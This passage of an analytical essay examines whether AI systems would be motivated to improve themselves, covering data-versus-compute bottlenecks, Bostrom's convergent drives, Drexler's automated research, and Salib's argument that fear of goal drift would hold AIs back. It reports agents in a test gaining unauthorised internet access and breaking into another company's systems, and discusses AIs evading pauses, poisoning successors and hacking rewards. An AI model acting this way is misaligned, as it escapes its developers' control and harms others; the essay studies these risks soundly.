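Suppose the first 12 flips are HTTHTTHTTHTT. The rule counts 4 heads and 8 tails, and gives heads a probability of 5/14, or about 0.36. With more flips in the same pattern, its prediction would get closer to 1/3. A learner that can recognise repeating patterns would be almost certain that the next flip will be heads. Both use the same 12 flips, so the learner's advantage comes entirely from its algorithm. But if the coin is fair and the flips are independent, no algorithm can predict the next flip with better than 50% accuracy, and the only way to find out the result is to flip the coin.

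How far raw power can replace information depends on how much a system has missed in the data it already has. People who think science is full of unnoticed patterns will expect a great deal from better thinking, while those who think scientists have already found most of what their data contain will want more experiments.

Yudkowsky's strongest example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself. It became far better than any human without using the knowledge of the game that people had built up over centuries. He sees no strong reason why a general AI couldn't overtake human science in a similar way. But a computer that knows the rules of Go can turn computing power directly into experience, because it can produce as many accurate games as it likes. It can't yet simulate a living cell that accurately, because nobody has a complete set of rules for one.

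The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues the opposite in *Thinkism*, published on The Technium. He calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". No machine could discover how cells age just by reading everything biologists have written, he says, because biologists haven't yet collected enough of the right data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a faster mind can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists 1,000 times smarter would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations would help, but people would have to test them against real cells and particles, which takes time. Kelly accepts that a super-AI would speed up science but doesn't expect instant discoveries.

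Yudkowsky agrees with some of this. He writes that if astronomers thought twice as fast, they might only be twice as frustrated about the shortage of telescope time. Theoretical mathematics is at the other extreme, because progress there depends almost entirely on thinking. To judge the fields in between, he looks at whether laboratories close at night. Physicists and astronomers use accelerators and telescopes every minute they can, while most laboratories close so that researchers can sleep. If equipment were what limited the work in those laboratories, he reasons, researchers wouldn't leave it idle.

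That test is clever, but it doesn't distinguish a shortage of equipment from a shortage of time. A biologist can go home at night because the cells have to grow before there is anything to look at. Even with equipment to spare, a biologist who never slept might not get the result any sooner.

Protein folding has since provided a partial test. Yudkowsky and Kelly both discuss a scenario in which an AI learns to predict protein structures, orders custom proteins from a laboratory, and uses them to build molecular machines. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting the structure of a single protein. It learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. So the existing data contained far more than people had extracted from it, as Yudkowsky expected, but experimenters had to collect it first.

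Yudkowsky had also written that if protein structure prediction turned out to be a purely cognitive problem, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. It hasn't followed, which suggests that the remaining steps need more than good predictions of protein structure. This doesn't refute his scenario, because AlphaFold isn't a general AI that could have designed the machines and arranged the experiments.

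### Learning without limit

More data and more speed may not help a learner that has the wrong assumptions. Hall asks whether there is a level of ability, which he calls universality, from which a program could improve itself without limit. Many AI researchers doubted it and called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". One argument for their view is that every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some explanations over others. A strong bias lets it learn quickly but restricts what it can learn. Laplace's rule, for example, quickly learns how often a coin lands heads but will never discover a repeating pattern, no matter how many flips it is given or how fast it runs.

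Hall's answer is the scientific community. A single scientist can get stuck with a bad bias, but other scientists have different ones, and over time some of them will find a bias that fits the part of the world they study. Alfred Wegener, for example, proposed continental drift against geological orthodoxy. Hall sees no upper limit to what such a community can learn. He concludes that AIs will have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before they can improve themselves without limit.

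If Hall is right, a system could have a reason to seek out or build minds that differ from its own. Ten identical copies would think more in total, but they would start with the same bias and might all get stuck in the same place.

Yudkowsky has less faith in communities. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a four-month game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote, and won. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people combine their abilities inefficiently, and thinks that AIs with faster communication could do much better. But he also says that the team played at a far higher level than its best individual members, which helps Hall's case. Since both sides can see the whole board, chess can test how well people combine their thinking, but not whether a community is better at finding new information.

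The computer scientist Pei Wang treats both shortages as permanent. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. A real system has finite processing capacity, has to respond in time, and may always meet something its experience hasn't prepared it for. By this definition, no upgrade could give an intelligent system all the information or power it might use. But one shortage can be much larger than the other, and the system still has to decide whether to get more information or more power next.

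### What holds back AI research

AI research is a useful test because AI systems now do some of it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists examples such as finding better training algorithms and helping to write code for new AI systems. Hall had expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers.

Eth and Davidson ask how quickly AI systems that can do all the work of AI research could improve their software without any more hardware. Their definition of software includes training methods, data and the tools around a model, so it covers some information as well as algorithms. The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles in capacity for each doubling of the total research effort so far. If *r* is 2, doubling the total effort doubles software capacity twice, whereas at 0.5 it takes four times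 the total effort to double capacity once.

When AI systems do the research, better software also means more research labour. If doubling the software's capacity doubles the labour, and adding researchers doesn't make each one less productive, each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. For example, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last if *r* = 2, and twice as long if *r* = 0.5.

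For image recognition, the research group Epoch estimated that *r* was about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for four other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson allow for improvements not included in these figures, and their best guess is between 1 and 4. In that range, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would not be enough to stop AI researchers from speeding up.

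Eth and Davidson then reduce the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power was growing throughout the period that Epoch studied. Some of the progress that seemed to come from researchers' work may have come from having more computers for experiments. Researchers may also have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, which would run out if the hardware stopped growing. The new range includes values above and below 1, so it doesn't settle whether progress would speed up. Eth and Davidson put the probability of a speed-up at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene.

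Information and power are especially hard to separate in AI research, because an experiment usually means training or running a model, so researchers use computing power to get information. An AI system that didn't know which of two training methods was better might look for more processors to test them, just as a biologist would look for a laboratory.

AI researchers could get more information from the same computers in several ways. More efficient algorithms would reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. The researchers could also check for mistakes before an experiment and stop it as soon as the result was clear. Eth and Davidson suggest that, with plenty of AI labour and little computing power, researchers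 might give up machine learning and design systems by hand. But small experiments may be a poor guide to much larger models, and the extra care might slow the researchers down.

Time can also be the scarce input. A large model can take months to train, and its successor may have to wait until that training is finished. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the next training run. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could make the run a third as long and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, an unlimited number of runs would take 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months in total.

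Real training runs can't keep getting shorter forever. If no run could take less than a week, the runs in this example would reach that limit after about seven months. After that, there could be only one new model a week, however much better each was than the last. Ord examines the general version of this problem, using "generation time" to mean the time from one system to its improved successor. He shows that ability can become infinite at a finite date, as some mathematical models predict, only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Ability isn't expected to become infinite in reality, but the result shows that larger improvements can't fully make up for a long generation time.

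Ord also points out that the usual measure of progress in these models is efficiency. An AI that does the same work with half the computing power can run twice as many copies of itself, but the copies are no more intelligent. He calls this a "labour explosion" and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. This is a serious gap when the question is what a system would choose, because the models leave out one of its main options, becoming more intelligent. Ord presumes that the best path would improve both efficiency and intelligence.

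### What a system would choose to improve

A shortage gives a goal-directed system a reason to look for ways around it. Yudkowsky notes that a rational agency will try to get past an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks won't try to push out a rod that is absorbing their neutrons. If slow instruments are the bottleneck, better instruments become more valuable and everything else becomes less valuable. A system that lacks data from the world would therefore want sensors, laboratories, databases, and access to people who can answer questions. One that lacks computing power would want to add processors and rewrite its algorithms. One that is short of time would want faster tests and shorter training runs.

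Inferring what a system lacks from what it acquires is risky. Suppose a developer finds that an AI has been trying to get more processors. The AI may want to think longer about what it already knows, or it may want to run experiments because it doesn't know enough. Better algorithms might satisfy it in the first case, while in the second, giving it the experimental results might remove its reason to seek processors.

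A system may also start with a lesser shortage because it is quicker or cheaper to fix. Rewriting code can take hours, while building a new instrument can take months. So even a system that mainly lacks data might begin with its software, as long as better software would help it learn more from the data it has.

It might also misjudge which shortage it has, since even Lenat and Yudkowsky couldn't agree on why Eurisko had stalled.

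A system may not need to make its own improvements. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether a single AI project could race ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky describes one extreme in which AI systems are too different to share improvements and the leading projects keep their discoveries secret, so a system has to improve itself. At the other extreme, which is closer to Hanson's view, AI systems are similar enough to trade improvements. An inventor then gains more by selling a useful discovery than by keeping it, and systems that fall behind can catch up cheaply. Yudkowsky compares these lagging systems to China, whose economy was growing at about 8% a year while Australia's grew at 3%, because China could import knowledge others had already produced.

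A system that can buy upgrades might do better to earn money for them than to work on itself. Yudkowsky and Hanson could therefore agree about what limits a system's ability and still disagree about how it would behave.

### Evidence that would decide between the views

The most direct way to find out which input is scarce is to increase one while holding the other fixed. An AI company could give a research project many more AI researchers but no more computing power. If software improved in proportion to the extra labour, ideas would have been the scarce input. If it hardly improved, the researchers would have needed more computing power to run experiments. A second project with the same researchers and more computing power would show how far each input can replace the other. Companies have little reason to hold back computing power from a successful project, so Eth and Davidson suggest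 looking at history instead, for example by studying whether the transformer, the design behind today's language models, depended on the rapid growth of hardware at the time.

Researchers could test Kelly's argument by giving AI systems of increasing ability the same data, everything biologists had published up to a certain date, and asking them to predict the results of later experiments. If more capable systems kept making better predictions, better thinking would be making up for the lack of new data. If many different systems all stopped improving at about the same accuracy, the published work probably lacked the information needed to do better. One system's failure to improve would prove little, since Laplace's rule also stops improving on a sequence that a better learner could predict perfectly.

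These tests would show what limits a system's ability, but not what the system would choose. To find that out, researchers could give it a goal and a fixed budget to spend on data, computing power, changes to its own code, or the task itself, and then vary the prices. A system that switched from data to computing power as soon as data became slightly more expensive would be treating the two as nearly interchangeable. If it kept buying data at almost any price, it would be acting as if nothing else could replace data. The researchers could also measure how much each purchase improved the system's results, to check whether it had correctly identified its own shortage.

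## When the motive is weak or absent

A system that can divide its budget among data, processors, its own code and its task might reasonably spend everything on the task. How much it would gain from improving itself depends on how demanding its goal is and how much of its budget the improvement would use. It also can't choose to change itself if that isn't among the actions it considers. Its developers may still make it more capable, whether or not it has a motive to improve itself.

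### Easy and limited goals

A machine that fetches coffee needs roughly the abilities of a waiter. Once it can find the kitchen, work the coffee maker and carry a full cup nearly every time, extra intelligence would barely improve its results. Some people hope to use this as a safety measure. They suggest that if researchers gave a general AI system only moderately hard goals, it would improve itself only as far as those goals require.

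Even a system with a limited goal may have reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom describes an expected-utility maximiser whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it still can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it can raise its expected utility by using extra resources to check its work and correct any mistakes. Each round of tests adds less expected utility than the last, but if testing has no downside and the system has nothing better to do, it will keep testing and acquiring resources for more tests. Even a system that only has to tell someone what 1 + 1 is could go on like this, since a short circuit in its screen might keep the answer from displaying correctly.

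The argument depends heavily on the checks having no downside. Suppose the system is 99.9% sure it has succeeded, success is worth 1, and each check removes half the remaining chance of failure.

| Cost of each check | Number of checks worth making |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 3 |
| 0.00001 | 6 |
| 0 | No limit |

Cutting the penalty for each check to a tenth adds only three to the number worth making, while eliminating it removes the limit. Even a tiny penalty for using time or resources would therefore make this system stop checking quickly. But the penalty has to be part of its utility function and cover everything it might use. If the system loses utility for the electricity it consumes but not for taking over other people's computers, it can still run checks on those computers without penalty.

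Bostrom's example, which is about acquiring resources, gives the system much less reason to rewrite itself. A smarter version might notice errors that the present one can't, but with only 0.1% of doubt left, a rewrite could add at most 0.001 to its expected utility. A faulty rewrite might make it melt the paperclips down. If the chance of that were more than about one in a thousand, the system should leave its code alone and buy another set of scales.

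Designers could also build a system that accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 99% chance of delivering the coffee. Such a system, known as a satisficer, has no reason to prefer or reject a plan that involves improving itself. A chess program that finds two equally quick checkmates usually plays whichever it found first, and a satisficer may choose between acceptable plans just as arbitrarily. Most searches will probably find simple plans first, which makes self-improvement less likely but doesn't rule it out.

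A goal can also be limited but hard. Suppose a system has one month to prove one theorem and a 5% chance of succeeding. If spending the first week on better search methods would raise that chance to 30%, the system has a strong reason to improve itself, even though it has only one task. The earlier example of a system with N tasks left counted only whole tasks, but a long task can leave plenty of time for an improvement to help. People want advanced AI largely for problems they find hard, so most of its uses are unlikely to involve easy goals.

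The engineer Eric Drexler puts more weight on how long a goal lasts. A translation system's goal is to translate the text in front of it, and making the system more intelligent doesn't make that goal longer-term. Any effort it put into its own long-term development wouldn't help with the task, so developers who optimise it for speed and economy will tend to remove such behaviour. Drexler supports this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, a superintelligent system could have goals that it completes within seconds.

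This is a good reply to anyone who assumes the motive must grow with intelligence. But it doesn't help with a system whose owner has told it to run a company or cure a disease, and nothing stops people from setting such goals.

### When improvement costs more than it returns

Even a system with an ambitious goal has no reason to make an improvement that brings no net benefit. Bostrom's first exception is an agent that can get reliable expert advice and so may have little need for intelligence and knowledge of its own. Suppose an agent answers medical questions, and a right answer is worth 1. Alone, it is right 70% of the time, and with a great deal of study it could reach 85%. It can also ask a specialist who is right 95% of the time and charges the equivalent of 0.05 per question. Asking yields 0.90 per question, which is more than the agent could get by studying, so it should not study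 however many questions it expects. If the fee rose to 0.15, asking would yield only 0.80. If studying then used up 10 units of utility, it would be worthwhile for an agent that expected more than 200 questions.

An agent that can ask an adviser no longer needs to be able to work out the answers itself. A language model that can call a calculator, for example, doesn't need to be able to do the arithmetic. The agent still has some reason to improve, because it has to recognise which advisers are reliable and understand what they tell it. It also adds to its knowledge when it asks about something it doesn't know.

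Knowledge and intelligence also take time to acquire and resources to store and run. Bostrom points out that an agent might therefore prefer to have less of both. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself there permanently. It then has less need for complex information processing, so it digests part of its brain.

Most versions of the argument consider only whether an agent would stop improving, but an agent might also give up abilities it already has. The sea squirt does this when it digests its brain, which it no longer needs because it will never have to swim again. A system that might get a different job next month has a reason to keep abilities it isn't using. Software can also move them to cheap storage and load them again later, which an animal can't do with brain tissue. Machines are therefore probably less likely than animals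 to discard abilities permanently.

Some improvements bring no benefit even when they take little effort. Bostrom argued against Omohundro that an agent can safely leave its inconsistent beliefs alone if it never meets a clever bookmaker who could exploit them. A delivery robot might give rain a 40% chance and dry weather a 65% chance, which can't both be right. If it would pack the same waterproof cover either way, correcting the estimates would be wasted effort.

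Bostrom extends this caution to very powerful agents. Even a superintelligence with no rivals might not develop a technology if it foresees no use for it or strongly prefers early results to later ones. Its values might also forbid the technology, or it might see the technology as a threat to its own stability. If an agent has rivals, they may already have taken the resources it would need.

The best reply to these exceptions is that improvement gets easier as technology advances. Bostrom expects mature technology to make resources far easier to obtain, since building and launching one successful self-reproducing space probe could eventually open up much of the universe. Improvements with very small benefits could then be worthwhile. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build computers that work out how to run the planet better, or to build stronger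 defences around it.

However, an agent has to get through the stages that take many resources before it reaches the ones that take few. If the early improvements return less than they use, and the agent doesn't expect them to lead to anything better, it may never make them. Bostrom accepts that agents without the technology to expand efficiently may often find expansion not worthwhile. His exceptions therefore describe a system with modest means fairly well, unless someone else funds its improvement.

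### When self-modification is not among the options

A different objection is that a goal doesn't tell a system how to pursue it. In an online debate about Omohundro's drives, one critic argued that general intelligence is only a potential, and that a system uses no more of it than its design makes it use. An AI told to reach Africa, but not how or when, might wait for continental drift to take it there. The critic said people find this absurd because evolution made them impatient, but someone would have to give a machine a preference for speed or efficiency. The critic also thought the usual warnings about AI were inconsistent, because they assume that a system will improve itself without being designed to, but won't be friendly to people unless its designers make it so.

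Several people replied that designers don't need to specify the means. Nobody tells a chess program which moves lead to checkmate, yet it finds them. Others pointed out that people build AI to solve problems and will usually want the solutions soon, so they will include a preference for speed. An idle program is certainly possible, but that is little evidence about the programs people would bother to write.

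Waiting is also risky, even for a perfectly patient machine. If the continents approached each other at 2.5 centimetres a year, an AI 1,000 kilometres from Africa would have to wait 40 million years. Even with a one in ten million chance of breaking down each year, it would have only a 2% chance of surviving that long. It therefore has a reason to leave soon. This shows how a goal can produce a preference that its designers never wrote down, though it doesn't prove that the AI would improve itself.

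The critic conceded that a full expected-utility maximiser would have such drives, but doubted that anyone would build one by accident. That part of the objection still holds, since only a goal-directed system has the motive. *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* raises a related doubt about programs without an explicit goal-directed architecture. Omohundro expects a system to make its goals explicit so that they survive later modifications, but a program that "just happens" to make intelligent decisions may have no goals to make explicit.

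The claim that designers must also define the method has held up less well. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's engineers can give its model Claude a loosely specified problem and let it work out what to do. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting after another and, in about two hours, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. Humans still chose the goal, and Anthropic reports that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at pursuing them.

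A 2018 post from a research project at Utrecht University, *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, makes the objection more precisely. An optimiser looks for solutions within a search space, the set of possibilities that its designers defined. For a chess program, that space is the game of chess. The post argues that the program's goal has no meaning outside that space, so no amount of computing power could lead the program to steal processors or torture grandmasters, whether it uses hand-written rules, evolution or a neural network.

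This is right about ordinary chess programs. If a program can output only legal moves, running it a million times faster will just give it better legal moves. Omohundro's chess robot can break into computers only because he imagined it with such actions already available and enough knowledge of the world to know how they would be useful.

The post says it begs the question to reply that a system could have a wider search space. It argues that designers who teach chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill people shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. But this accepts the claim Omohundro needs about systems with wide search spaces, so the only remaining question is whether people will build them. The post doubts that a fully general search space would be manageable, since it would have to be infinite in so many ways.

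Developers have since built agents that can choose from a very wide range of actions without anyone listing them in advance. A language-model agent that can write code and run commands can do almost anything that a person could do at the same keyboard. It may be able to edit its own instructions, install a better tool or rent another computer. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch in its current environment. The request gave little detail about how to proceed, but the AI trained a small model without further help. When Conitzer asked it to improve the model, it tried and evaluated many changes, apparently with some success. Although the model was far less capable than the AI that built it, and every step followed from a request, the example shows that ordinary agents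 can now build AI.

An agent may also have many more actions available than its designers intend. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, recount an incident in which OpenAI was running agents on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into another company's systems. They weren't improving themselves, but they did go beyond what their developers had meant to allow. Unlike the rules of chess, which limit a chess program by definition, a restriction on a general agent works only if the software enforces it.

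The objection still has some force for particular kinds of self-improvement. Most agents can change their notes, tools and instructions but can't retrain themselves, because they don't have access to the parameters of the model they run on. An agent may also overlook an option it has. Language models seem less likely to overlook self-improvement, because they have learned from a great deal of human writing, including discussions of machines that improve themselves.

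### Improvement without a motive in the system

A system that never considers changing itself can still become more capable if people or other systems do the work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" means only that AI contributes to the process that produces better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the process can involve a combination of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, without any one AI rewriting itself.

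Drexler gave the most detailed version of this idea in a 2019 report. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and developing chips. None of them requires a system that is competent at everything. As AI systems take over more of these tasks, they speed up the research that produces the next systems, and the cycle can continue until people do very little of the work. Each system only has to finish its own task, so none needs a lasting goal that its own improvement would serve.

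Drexler also expects developers to prefer this arrangement. A company can collect data from many copies of a system, use it to train a better version centrally, and test that version before releasing it. A single system that modified itself would have only its own experience to learn from, and would be harder to test. Any technology that could produce a self-improving agent could also automate ordinary research, probably sooner. Drexler concludes that developers would gain little by building the whole process into one agent.

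In this picture, the goals that Bostrom called convergent persist. Companies compete for computing power and better technology, so the industry as a whole pursues both, even if no AI system does. Drexler compares these tendencies to tropisms, like a plant's growth towards light, and warns against treating them as evidence of a single will.

The development of language models fits much of this account. Developers train successive versions of a model and release each one as a fixed product, and the models help write the code for their successors. But Drexler expected systems to be more specialised than the ones developers built, and he saw no natural role for general-purpose agents in AI research. Companies now use the same general models to write code, review it and run experiments. Four years after the report, Drexler acknowledged that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought,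 and that people would probably build them even though he still saw no compelling need.

Developers now assign a large share of AI research to their models. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the share of OpenAI's research computing power used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

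Some of this work is research in a fuller sense. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

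This is evidence that AI can improve quickly without the models wanting to improve themselves or their successors, but it isn't evidence that they have such a motive. The motive therefore matters less than it did for Omohundro, who needed it to explain why a machine would start working on better machines. Commercial competition now explains that work regardless of what any machine wants. For forecasting the pace of progress, the companies' plans and computing budgets are more useful than their models' instrumental goals.

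The motive still matters when the developers' instructions conflict with the system's goals. If a company decides to pause, a system that improves AI only because people tell it to will stop when told to, but one with its own reason to continue might look for a way around the decision. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could also "poison" the development of their successors, even while work goes ahead as planned. The developers would then get unrequested changes along with the improvement they asked for.

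Human approval may not prevent this. Conitzer considers an arrangement in which AI does all the research and people only approve its proposals. He doubts that reviewers who no longer understood the work would reject a proposal that a more capable AI told them was safe, and compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. The system's own preferences could then determine what changes, even though people formally approve every change.

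Researchers have been slow to adapt to this mixture of instruction and possible motive. Before the first formal workshop on recursive self-improvement at a major AI conference, the online magazine Foom reported that people had largely not updated older risk assessments to fit modern AI development. One of the workshop's organisers said the work was at an early stage and that safety research would be welcome, while the AI researcher David Krueger called the whole pursuit "unconscionable".

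A company that assigns AI research to a model also removes most of the conditions that would otherwise keep the motive weak. It gives the model a difficult, long-running goal, pays for the computers, and makes changing AI systems part of the model's normal work. The model may still have no goal of its own that a better successor would serve. But if it has one, it is far better placed to act on that goal than a machine that fetches coffee.

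## Why the risk of changed goals could hold a system back

A system with a demanding goal, the means to improve itself and plenty of time may still have a good reason not to change itself, because doing so might change its goals. Omohundro thought self-improvement was close to unstoppable, but he also warned that even a subtle change of goals would be very bad by the system's present goals. He imagined an agent that loves books. If a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gave it the goal of burning them, it would spend its time destroying what it now wants to protect.

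A system deciding whether to change its goals would judge the change by the goals it has now, even though the changed system wouldn't regret it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a paperclip-making AI that considers switching to thumbtacks. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will usually reject the switch.

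Omohundro expected this danger to make systems careful, but not to stop them from improving themselves. He thought they would study their own workings and make their goals explicit before changing anything.

### Salib's argument

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks many AI systems would not want to improve themselves. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) accepts the usual case for fearing advanced AI and applies it to an AI's own choices. People have reason to fear a machine more capable than they are because they don't know how to make it pursue the goals they intend (the alignment problem), and because a capable machine with other goals will compete with them for resources. Both reasons also apply to an AI that builds a more capable one. In Salib's story, a paperclip AI builds a stronger AI to collect the world's steel, and realises its mistake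 when the steel AI starts taking apart the computers the paperclip AI runs on.

Salib argues that the paperclip AI couldn't ensure its successor shared its goals just by giving it the same training objective. The AI could copy that objective because it is already code, whereas nobody can write human values down as code.

The objective may refer to the system that has it. If the first AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that objective gets credit only for its own paperclips. The first AI has then built a more capable competitor for steel.

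It could avoid this by having both systems use a single objective, stored in one place, so that success means the same thing for both. But training a system on an objective doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue it. In what researchers call goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training, and keeps pursuing it in situations where the two differ. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. The training levels always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers then gave it levels with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

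Suppose the first AI learned to make paperclips by bending metal and came to value the bending itself. Its successor, trained on the same objective, discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting instead. The successor does better on the objective, but it is a disaster by the first AI's own goals because it will use up the metal on casting, which the first AI considers worthless.

Salib expects misgeneralisation to be the normal result for capable systems trained by reward. Many goals fit the training data equally well, and a system that happens to adopt one of them gets rewarded for pursuing it further. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. It's easier to decide what to do in the morning by thinking about breakfast than by thinking about one's genetic fitness. Finally, developers throw out systems that pursue the objective too literally, for instance by hacking the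 software that keeps the score. These are sensible reasons, but they show only that misgeneralisation is likely when training leaves the goal ambiguous. Levels with spare keys would have taught the chest-opening AI something different. A builder can remove only the ambiguities it thinks of, so it still has reason to worry about the others.

An AI's learned goals are spread across billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to read. Copying the goals directly would solve the problem, but the AI would first have to understand its own network well enough to find them, and that is one of the main things human researchers are trying to do.

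An AI also risks changing its goals when it modifies itself. In *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview, the host suggests that there can be no conflict with only one party involved. Salib answers that an AI which adds parameters to its own network and resumes training could change its goals too. It could start as a paperclip maximiser and end as something that hacks its own reward. When readers suggested that a system could make small changes and undo any that went wrong, Salib replied that the changed system would want to keep its new goals and so wouldn't restore the old version.

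### Six orders and a predicted plateau

According to Salib, whether a particular AI would hold back depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved system with its current goals. These abilities could emerge in six orders.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the system does | Danger to people, on Salib's first estimate |
|---|---|---|
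| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

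"Align" here means align with the AI's own goals, which may be terrible for everyone else. An AI that can align improved versions of itself in this sense is more dangerous to people, because the risk of changed goals no longer gives it a reason to put off improving itself.

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because each ability seems to require the one before. To see the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must understand that and also be good at AI research. Since only a rare kind of capable successor is aligned, the AI will probably find many ways to build an unaligned one first. People fit the same pattern, since nearly everyone can understand the danger in *Terminator 2*, few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

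He adds that the more dangerous orders in which AIs could gain these abilities would be likely only in worlds that are safer for some other reason. If AIs tend to learn alignment before they learn to improve AI, alignment must be easier than AI research, which people can already do, so people should solve alignment soon too. If AIs learn alignment before they can even see the risk, alignment must arise without anyone aiming for it. Perhaps any sufficiently intelligent system would discover and adopt the same moral truths, and those truths might suit us.

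The first of these arguments depends on alignment being one problem, equally hard for everybody. A comment on *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem*, a forum post that makes a similar case to Salib's, gives a reason to doubt this. Two systems produced by machine learning probably have more in common with each other than with a human mind, so it may be much easier for an AI to make a successor like itself than for us to make a machine like us. An AI can also run experiments on copies of itself. In that case, AIs could solve their version of the problem while ours remained unsolved.

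The ranking also treats the ability to see the risk as all-or-nothing. Salib's evidence that AIs can see the risk is that GPT-4 could explain it, but explaining the argument when asked is much easier than noticing, halfway through a routine upgrade, that it applies.

Based on the third order, he predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly the abilities of an average person, "at least if AIs have their way", because they will understand the danger before they can avoid it. People and AIs would then be working on alignment with about the same abilities, and people would have a fair chance of finishing first.

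Salib first circulated the paper in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and progress has not levelled off since. The best systems now do better than the average person on most cognitive work that a computer can do. In November 2026, Conitzer wrote that it had become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently expect to remain beyond AI for long. The plateau was wrong as a forecast of how capable AI would be by now.

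Salib's forecast was about what AIs would choose, but people have decided to train each new model and paid for it. Salib allowed for this. He warned that humans could waste the pause by pushing AI past human level themselves, and he said in the 2024 interview that the leading laboratories were deliberately building systems to help with AI research. Conitzer notes that people still carry out some of the steps.

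The models' part in this work is a slightly better test. If they had goals to protect and found Salib's argument convincing, we might expect them to deliberately delay the work. Instead, they took on a rapidly growing share of Anthropic's research and development during 2026. Perhaps they have no lasting goals that a successor could threaten, or their training to follow instructions outweighs such goals. A model might also see no point in refusing work that another model would do.

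### Gans's jungle

The economist Joshua Gans reached a related conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). The model describes a "jungle" economy, in which any agent can seize everything that weaker agents own. Each person has a strength *s* between 0 and 1 and owns resources *f*(*s*). An AI that wants only paperclips enters with no resources and a strength of 0. It can become stronger by spending resources, and needs a total of *c*(*s*) to reach strength *s*.

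If the AI can do this by itself, it may end up with everything. Each small increase in strength lets it rob slightly stronger people, and it keeps going as long as they own more than the increase costs. When

*f*(*s*) > *c*′(*s*) for every *s*,

where *c*′(*s*) is the cost of the next bit of strength, it never has a reason to stop.

Gans then also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. Together, these assumptions reverse the result. The specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI, whose strength is 0, and would use everything it seized to become stronger still. The paperclip AI therefore leaves the specialist off, because it can then make at least a few paperclips, whereas switching the specialist on would leave it with none.

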